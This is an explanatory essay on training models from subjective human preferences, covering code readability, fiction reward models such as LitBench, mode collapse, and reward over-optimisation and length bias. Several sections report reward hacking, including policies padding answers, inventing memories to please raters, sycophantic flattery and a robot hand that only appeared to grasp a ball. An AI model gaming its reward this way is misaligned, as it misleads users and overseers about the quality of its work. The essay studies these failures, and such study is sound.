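Developers can also test how well people understand code instead of asking what they like. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies that compared ways of writing code. In 45 of them, researchers checked whether people could do a task correctly, such as predicting a program's output. In 27, they measured how long people took, and in nine they relied on opinions alone.

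A programmer who dislikes comments may still find a bug faster when they are there. If so, the preference is real, but following it slows the work. Vitale and colleagues suggest using reading time to build better datasets. The choice of task matters, though, because following a program step by step takes different skills from summarising its purpose. Timing programmers on a task also takes longer than asking them to vote, so it is better suited to checking a proposed style than to labelling thousands of pairs.

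### Adapting to a programmer or a team

Where programmers' tastes differ, the remaining option is to let the model's style vary. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) argues for a method that users can adjust, because novices may want explicit comments while experienced developers may prefer concise names and simpler logic. The simplest way to adjust the style is with a setting or a sentence in the prompt. This needs no ratings from the user, but it works only for preferences people can put into words.

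Learning the rest from examples is harder. Three ratings weren't enough in the experiment by Vitale and colleagues, and few programmers would rate a hundred snippets to train their coding assistant. Vitale and colleagues suggest first training the model on other people's ratings, so that it needs the personal examples only to learn how one developer differs from others.

Training on a team's preferences may be better than training on one person's. Team members can pool their judgements, which reduces the noise, and they usually want one style throughout a project. If two colleagues' assistants each learned a personal style, their shared files would soon mix heavily commented functions with bare ones. Sergeyuk and colleagues think that training a model on readability may work only within a company or a group with similar views on coding. For such a group, a developer could put the style guide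 in the prompt, use a linter to enforce the rules it can check, and collect comparisons from the people who will maintain the code.

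## Whose taste should a writing model learn?

Two careful readers of fiction may want opposite things from a story, and unlike colleagues who maintain the same code, they have no reason to settle on a style guide. Some writing tasks avoid this problem because the developer decides in advance which quality the raters should reward.

### One visible trait

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human choices to make GPT-2's writing happier, and another 5,000 to make it more vivid. Training on 20,000 choices hardly helped further, as raters preferred the resulting model to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for description.

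The trait took few human labels to learn, partly because raters could spot it easily. A continuation was at most 24 tokens long, and raters had no source to check. The reward model also started from GPT-2, which had probably already learned to distinguish cheerful from gloomy text. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-2 wrote some happy continuations, so training only had to make them more frequent.

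Raters didn't need to be very consistent. When choosing the happiest of four continuations, they picked the same one as the researchers 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. Over 5,000 choices, many of their individual mistakes would have cancelled out.

Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to write happy text by scoring its output with a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, perhaps because happy scenes in novels have little in common with positive product reviews.

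### Predicting which story readers will like

"Write a good story" gives raters much less guidance than "write something happy". *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) tested how well a reward model can predict the choices readers make without such guidance. It used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and readers upvote the ones they like.

Forum users voted on stories individually, so Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner. But older posts have had more time to collect votes, and the longer story won 65% of pairs. They therefore kept only pairs in which the newer story won by a clear margin, then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

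The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model reached only 65% accuracy when trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time. When trained on 1.03 million pairs chosen with regard to time but not length, it reached 70% and usually picked the longer story. The same model did better than both when trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs, though the comparison favours that training set because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

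The best reward models predicted the winner 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, scored 73%, and three smaller open models scored between 58% and 66%. Training a judge to write out its reasons before its verdict reduced accuracy from 78% to 72%.

These figures describe one forum's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

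The reward model was less successful with new stories and new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. When 46 people compared these pairs, they chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time, a small margin for the top and bottom of such a large group. Upvotes pool many readers' opinions, so a single reader should be harder to predict. The stories may also have been too alike for the choice to matter much.

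Fein and colleagues suggest that readers' reasons could improve on votes alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly uses people's written critiques to train reward models, and its training data includes some of the LitBench pairs.

### Experts and ordinary readers

Forum votes can't show whether trained writers would choose the same stories. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same pairs of texts to 28 expert writers and 516 other readers with college degrees. Nearly all the experts came from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American degree in creative writing.

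The experts wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, separately, the one closer to the author's style. No expert judged their own work.

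The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage, with their agreement (kappa) in brackets.

| Readers | AI passage from | Better written | Closer in style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | prompted models | 27% (0.41) | 29% (0.58) |
| General readers | prompted models | 57% (0.08) | 51% (0.10) |
| Experts | fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% (0.67) | 74% (0.54) |
| General readers | fine-tuned GPT-4o | 70% (0.12) | 80% (0.26) |

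The percentages for prompted models are calculated from odds ratios, which make the gap look larger. For writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.13, which means experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one. This can look like a preference of nearly eight to one because the odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds.

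In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) studied the reasons readers gave. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

General readers barely agreed with one another, so their 57% preference for prompted AI writing is a slight lean among many different tastes. A reward model trained on their votes would learn this lean, but a different mix of raters could easily reverse it. The majority would switch to the human passages if experts cast more than about 24% of the votes on these pairs. A developer who hires raters without considering their background may therefore decide by accident which style wins.

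Fine-tuning on an author's books changed the experts' minds, and it used demonstrations instead of preferences. The researchers cut each book into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to reproduce the excerpt from the description. The median cost was $81 per author. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and the researchers attribute part of the experts' change of mind to the loss of clichés. The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the human writers, however, because it was trained on every book and they had seen only 20 excerpts.

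### Readers' choices or trained judgement?

One view is that a writing model should learn what its readers like. If most people enjoy a story, no hidden fact makes them wrong, as one would if they misdated a bridge. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that general readers are closer to the book-buying public than MFA students are. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared passages blind and 54% preferred the AI text.

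Expert standards change too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the critic Mark McGurl on how the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. A reward model trained on experts' preferences in 1950 would have learned a different standard of good writing from one trained decades later.

The argument for learning from experts is that they notice things that matter later. Readers may prefer an easy passage after two minutes but tire of its style over 300 pages, which a test with 450-word excerpts can't detect. Experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did, which gives a reward model more consistent preferences to learn.

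But the experts may agree because of similar schooling rather than better judgement. All of them lived in the United States, and nearly all had gone through the same kind of programme. Many of the 21 writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed also lost confidence in their taste when they learned they had preferred AI writing, which makes it harder to treat expert opinion as a fixed standard.

I think a writing model should usually learn the taste of its intended readers. A model that writes product descriptions should learn from shoppers, and one that helps a novelist revise should learn from that novelist or from editors of similar books. Cost isn't much of an obstacle to using experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 for ten judgements of writing quality, and at that rate 5,000 judgements would cost $37,500. Training on a mix of readers' and experts' judgements is harder to justify,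 because the result depends on the proportions, and a weak KL penalty can then turn a slim majority's taste into the only style the model uses.

### The same joke five times

Even well-chosen raters see only a few outputs at a time, so they can't penalise a model for repeating itself across conversations. A joke about a coffee that got "mugged" may deserve to win every comparison it appears in, but people will get bored of it if the model tells it to everyone who asks for a joke about coffee.

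This loss of variety, often called mode collapse, is the characteristic failure of preference training for writing. The examples that Ziegler and colleagues published show a hint of it. In one, three people walk up to the counter at a police station. The model trained to write happy text continued the scene three times, and the officer smiled each time.

Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF made outputs less varied than training on demonstrations did. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes later work by Liu that points to the same stage of training, because variety fell after DPO but not after training on demonstrations. After preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing.

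*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Variety can shrink when most raters want the same thing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that it can also shrink when raters have no view about the content, because people tend to like text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have seen before and judge easily read text to be truer and better.

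To model the bias, Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is:

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes the policy's probability for each text proportional to

(reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

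If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, so training makes common texts more common even when they are no better than rare ones.

Suppose a model has to name a story's hero in one word, and it picks Jack 60% of the time and Otto 40%, though the names are equally good. With α = 0.57, raters choose Jack in 56% of comparisons. After training, the model picks Jack 65% of the time at β = 1, 83% at β = 0.2 and 94% at β = 0.1.

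The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

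These estimates may not apply directly to longer texts, because they seem to use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole text. If so, the exponent for a 200-token story at β = 0.1 would be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The effect could still be substantial, since long texts differ much more in total probability. If one of two equally good stories has a log-probability 0.25 higher per token, raters would choose it only 54% of the time, but training at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds relative to the other story by about four.

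A more serious problem is that two equally correct responses may differ in quality. If the more probable one is also clearer, raters were right to find it more helpful, and α overstates the bias. In addition, HelpSteer consists of chatbot responses, and readers may want something else from fiction. The winning stories in LitBench often had an unexpected twist, which is hard to explain if readers simply prefer the predictable, although a story with a surprising plot can still be written in familiar prose.

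Other parts of training can cause repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's fine-tuning data. A model could learn that cliché by imitating those stories, whatever raters thought of it. But training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that the output of some models trained on demonstrations varies more than the writing they are meant to match.

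It therefore seems plausible that typicality bias contributes to the loss of variety, but how much it contributes is unknown. If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons from the same kind of rater won't remove it, because the reward model will only learn it more accurately.

### Getting variety back

Changing the prompt recovers some of the lost variety without any training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. They reason that the most typical answer is a stock joke when the user requests one joke, but a varied set when the user requests a range of jokes.

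They compared this prompt with asking for one text at a time and with simply asking for five. A program scored variety from 0 to 100 by comparing the meanings of the texts, and people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems, program's score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, program's score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
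| Jokes, program's score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people's rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people's rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people's rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the program's scores, asking for five texts accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement, so the probabilities add fairly little. But when people judged stories, only the version with probabilities made a noticeable difference.

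*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favourable to the method. It tested what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model could list. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked plainly for all of them and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better when asked for probabilities, covering 93.8% against 92.4%. These questions have definite answers, so the results may not apply well to poems.

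Developers can also make variety part of the training objective, which separate comparisons of two outputs leave out. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a reinforcement-learning method in which special tokens determine which of several modes the model writes in. The method aims to keep quality high in all of them.

### Documents written for work

A report or slide deck for work has a purpose that a short story lacks, so we might expect professionals to agree more about which version is better. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of models on real work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare such documents and other work files. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which cover 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours each.

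For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then compared unlabelled work by people and models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The professionals may still have recognised some models' work, because Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name.

The professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. That is no higher than the 72.6% among the contractors who judged InstructGPT's replies, despite the professionals' extra time and expertise. The work they judged was much more complex, though, and they agreed more often when a weaker model had produced it, because the difference from the human version was easier to see.

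One difficulty is that a single choice has to reflect both accuracy and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in 2025, when graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the human version or better. It was especially strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so an accountant and a designer could reasonably rank the two models differently.

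OpenAI collected these comparisons to evaluate models, not to train a policy. Collecting enough of them for training would be slow. At an hour each, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries would take one person about 31 years of full-time work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the grader's agreement was roughly three quarters as far above chance as the professionals' agreement with each other. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers note that models often favour their own responses. A developer who trained a writing model against this grader could teach it GPT-5's taste instead of the professionals'.

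## What happens when a subjective criterion is optimised too far?

Any reward model, including an automated grader, can be good enough to choose between two ordinary outputs and still be a poor target for training. Its scores are estimates, so when training searches for outputs with high scores, it finds some that the reward model overrates as well as some that are good.

Suppose a model writes ten equally funny jokes, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reward model will overrate the top-scoring joke by about 1.5 points. With a thousand jokes, it will overrate the top-scoring joke by about 3.2 points, even though it is just as accurate, because a larger set of jokes is likely to include a larger error.

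If the jokes differ in quality, part of the rise in the score comes from funnier jokes. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, that part is half, so quality still rises, but half as fast as the score.

Quality can fall once the reward model's errors grow during training. For example, raters might compare answers of 50 to 200 words and usually choose the longer one because it contains more information. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and its data includes no 2,000-word answers, which people would find tedious. As the policy's answers get longer, their scores keep rising even after readers find them too long.

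Over-optimisation happens because the reward model is wrong, whereas preference collapse can happen even when it is right.

### Higher scores, worse summaries

To measure the effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Human raters then compared the policies' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

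With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the reference model and their summaries improved. As the penalty was loosened, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and then the summaries got worse. Eventually predicted and actual preference were anti-correlated, so a developer who used the scores to choose between the most heavily optimised policies would have tended to pick the worse one.

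The researchers note that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. The KL penalty keeps the policy near that range and discourages it from writing the same kind of summary every time.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Plotting such curves in detail takes more human judgements than most researchers can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model and treated its score as true quality.

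The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them. They could check the gold score at any point to see whether quality was still rising.

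They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it does change which responses users see. The KL divergence between the selected responses and ordinary ones is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely follows

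gain = d(a − bd)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and b measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce the rate. The gain is greatest at d = a/(2b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses.

| Responses sampled | KL (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
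| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

On these values, 16 samples achieve nearly 80% of the maximum gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum. Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

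Larger reward models had smaller values of b. Halving b in the example would double the maximum gain and move the peak to 25 nats. Reaching that peak would take about 200 billion samples, which is too many to draw in practice.

The best-fitting formula for reinforcement learning was d(a − b log d), though it probably fails when d is close to 0. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Each step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and some of the changes are unrelated to the reward. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. Best-of-n would need around 10^109 samples to reach that divergence, so a KL limit that suits one method can be useless for the other.

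Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't over-optimise sooner. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less from training because it started from a higher level.

### What a simulated rater cannot show

The peak in these experiments is the point at which a smaller reward model diverges from a larger "gold" model. People might have become dissatisfied earlier. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will seem to be improving. Gao and colleagues warn that real results may differ because reward models' errors are correlated.

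Their set-up also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want. As an example of this gap, they mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball. The gold model scores a given answer the same way every time, so the experiment doesn't include differences of taste or careless raters.

The human ratings in Stiennon and colleagues' study support the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall, but they don't confirm the formula or show where the peak would be for a task such as writing jokes.

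### DPO over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall for DPO, even though it has no separate reward model, and for two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summary comparisons, with seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

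With weak penalties, most models performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected outputs instead of widening it indefinitely, was less prone to this, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

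Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a training objective that constrains the model too loosely. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs in each pair have changed relative to each other. Many different policies can therefore fit the same pairs equally well, including some that have become more likely to write poor summaries that aren't in any pair.

For models of the same size, the usual training statistics, loss and accuracy on preference pairs, had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries, so they did not show when optimisation had gone too far.

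### Why subjective criteria are exposed

Suppose raters compare condolence letters and usually choose the ones that mention a specific memory of the person who died. A model trained on these choices may start putting three invented memories in every letter, and there is no test or answer key to catch the error.

If a policy learns to write programs that impress raters but don't work, developers will see a smaller share pass their tests. Developers can detect a decline in warmth, humour or helpfulness mainly by asking people again, and those people may like the same features that the reward model overrates.

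Length and a confident tone are hard to rule out because they often accompany good answers. A detailed answer is usually longer than a lazy one, and someone who knows a subject usually sounds more confident than someone who doesn't. Comparisons show that these features and approval go together, but seldom show whether people would still approve of the features without the substance. The same is true of agreement with the user, the feature involved in sycophancy.

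In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Summarisers became too wordy when trained for overall quality and too brief when trained for factual consistency, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

### Length as the main case

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human comparisons from WebGPT, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and artificial preferences about conversations.

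They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the scores within each group before and after training. Any gain that disappeared in this comparison came from longer answers. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
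| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the original model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward that favoured long answers and ignored their content did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of preferences. However, the win rates came from language models simulating human annotators, and these models may also favour long answers.

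Padding alone doesn't explain the last row, and some of the added length was probably useful, as it was in the Reddit summaries. On WebGPT's questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than training with the length reward (141 tokens against 118), but these longer answers won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length training also made answers longer and less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

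### Biases in current reward models

Developers have since worked hard to remove length bias, and some have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they wrote a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a correct but wordy one of nearly 480.

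The oldest reward model did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the wrong one, but it chose the wordy correct answer at a high rate, so it was evidently rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

All five also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and they scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. They favoured options in certain positions in a list and often rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion. Their scores also correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models, so training on those scores could slightly favour one model's style over another's.

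The researchers could identify these mistakes because most of their questions had known answers. Nobody can run the same test on poems, since there is no agreement on whether the longer poem deserved its higher score.

### Staying close and stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same quality at the same KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

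The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it also holds the policy back from real improvements. A developer therefore has to choose a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from the amount of data. In their simplified model, the quality of possible outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the greatest possible gain is

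σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of outputs that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and reveal nothing about the rest. Even perfect use of the data can't do better than finding the best suitable output among those 2M.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). For the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, a p of 1% would give about 6.5 nats. But nobody knows p for a real task, and the theory shows how the limit should grow with more data, not its exact value. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model instead of people, and they selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

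The safest way to find the stopping point is to save the policy at several stages and have raters compare its outputs with the reference model's. Judging 300 pairs at each of six stages would take 1,800 comparisons, under 3% of the number Stiennon and colleagues collected, and would measure each win rate to within about 6 percentage points. This catches changes that raters dislike, but to catch ones they enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, the developer also has to measure those features directly.

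### More comparisons and fresh ones

More data makes the reward model more accurate, but with sharply diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by 1.8. Gao and colleagues saw almost no benefit from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't.

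Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best quality each reward model could achieve. This quality grew roughly as √log M, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

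Where the comparisons come from may matter more than how many there are. If raters judge outputs from the partly trained policy, the new reward model learns about the outputs the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh comparisons before each, the final gain increases by

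b × d × log k

If a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, which is well past the peak, one round gives a gain of 0.8. Splitting the same distance into four equal rounds gives 6.3. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. The formula must also break down for very short rounds. Still, the calculation explains why collecting comparisons in several batches should be better than collecting them all at the start.

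Fresh comparisons can correct the reward model's guesses about unfamiliar outputs, but not a bias that raters share.

### Several reward models at once

Developers can also train several reward models and score each output cautiously, for example by taking the median score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. An output that exploits one model's mistake then gains little. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such ensembles with artificial labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious scoring can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially with noisy labels.

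Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with human preferences. They pretrained five models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different outputs more than half the time.

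Ensembles of five reward models were more reliable than single models, and they worked best when each member was pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is expensive, but members that share a pretrained model also share many of its errors. Averaging five members cuts the variance of their independent errors by 80% but does not reduce an error common to all five.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models sometimes shared the same errors. In one example, all five gave a high score to a long reply that didn't address the user's request. They had all learned from the same comparisons, so a preference for length in that data would affect all of them. Ensembles are therefore better at reducing errors specific to one reward model than biases that come from the raters.

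### Correcting for length

Even a known bias can be hard to remove from a reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of discouraging long answers, and none worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from improving at all on two of them. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the new answers beat those from normal training only 45% of the time.

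Balancing the WebGPT training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often reduced the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length from 0.72 to −0.13. However, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to reward-model training reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any dataset. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction changed how quality varied with the KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

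Fein and colleagues measured how a reward model's internal activity differed, on average, between wordy and concise answers, then removed that component before the model produced a score. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general test of reward models hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced the bias against doubt, but it couldn't stop the reward models from rewarding agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also making them less likely to reward agreement with correct ones.

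### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models, with four runs each for no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one.

| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
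| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so RLHF alone wasn't responsible.

Hedging adds words, so a length penalty lowers the score of "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1932" more than that of "It was 1932", which reward models already favour. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that when developers suppress one feature, training puts more pressure on others that also raise the score. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that greater confidence caused the wrong answers. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out the facts. The experiment also involved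 only one small policy and one reward model.

A developer could easily have missed the damage, because the answers were shorter and accuracy on a multiple-choice test was unchanged. Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have been enough to reveal it either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the policy being trained. They construct four reference models for which the same reward model gets identical test results, but training leads to different outcomes.

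A length correction published by other researchers shows how a fixed test can mislead. It reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But training and best-of-n choose among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

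Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different reference models. Developers would then measure the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the outputs. This test covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve improved the outputs of the optimised policy, but their developers hadn't checked a full set of other biases.

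## When do tests, rubrics or direct grades work better?

People's comparisons are most useful for qualities that nobody can check or write down. If a program can check an output, or an expert can list what a good one must contain, developers can train the model using that check or list instead. Each alternative has its own requirements and ways of failing.

| Signal | What it needs | How it typically fails |
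| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable reward | An answer key or tests | Wrong outputs pass |
| Rubric | Written criteria and a judge | Long outputs meet the criteria and add errors |
| Good/bad label | A clear line between the two | Raters draw the line in different places |
| Comparison | Two outputs and a rater who can tell them apart | The better of two bad outputs wins |

### Why mathematics and code moved to checks

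A program can check the final answer to an algebra problem against the known answer with very little computation, while a rater comparing two solutions may prefer the tidier one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made training on such checks famous. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this method works especially well for mathematics and code because answer checks and test cases can replace the reward model.

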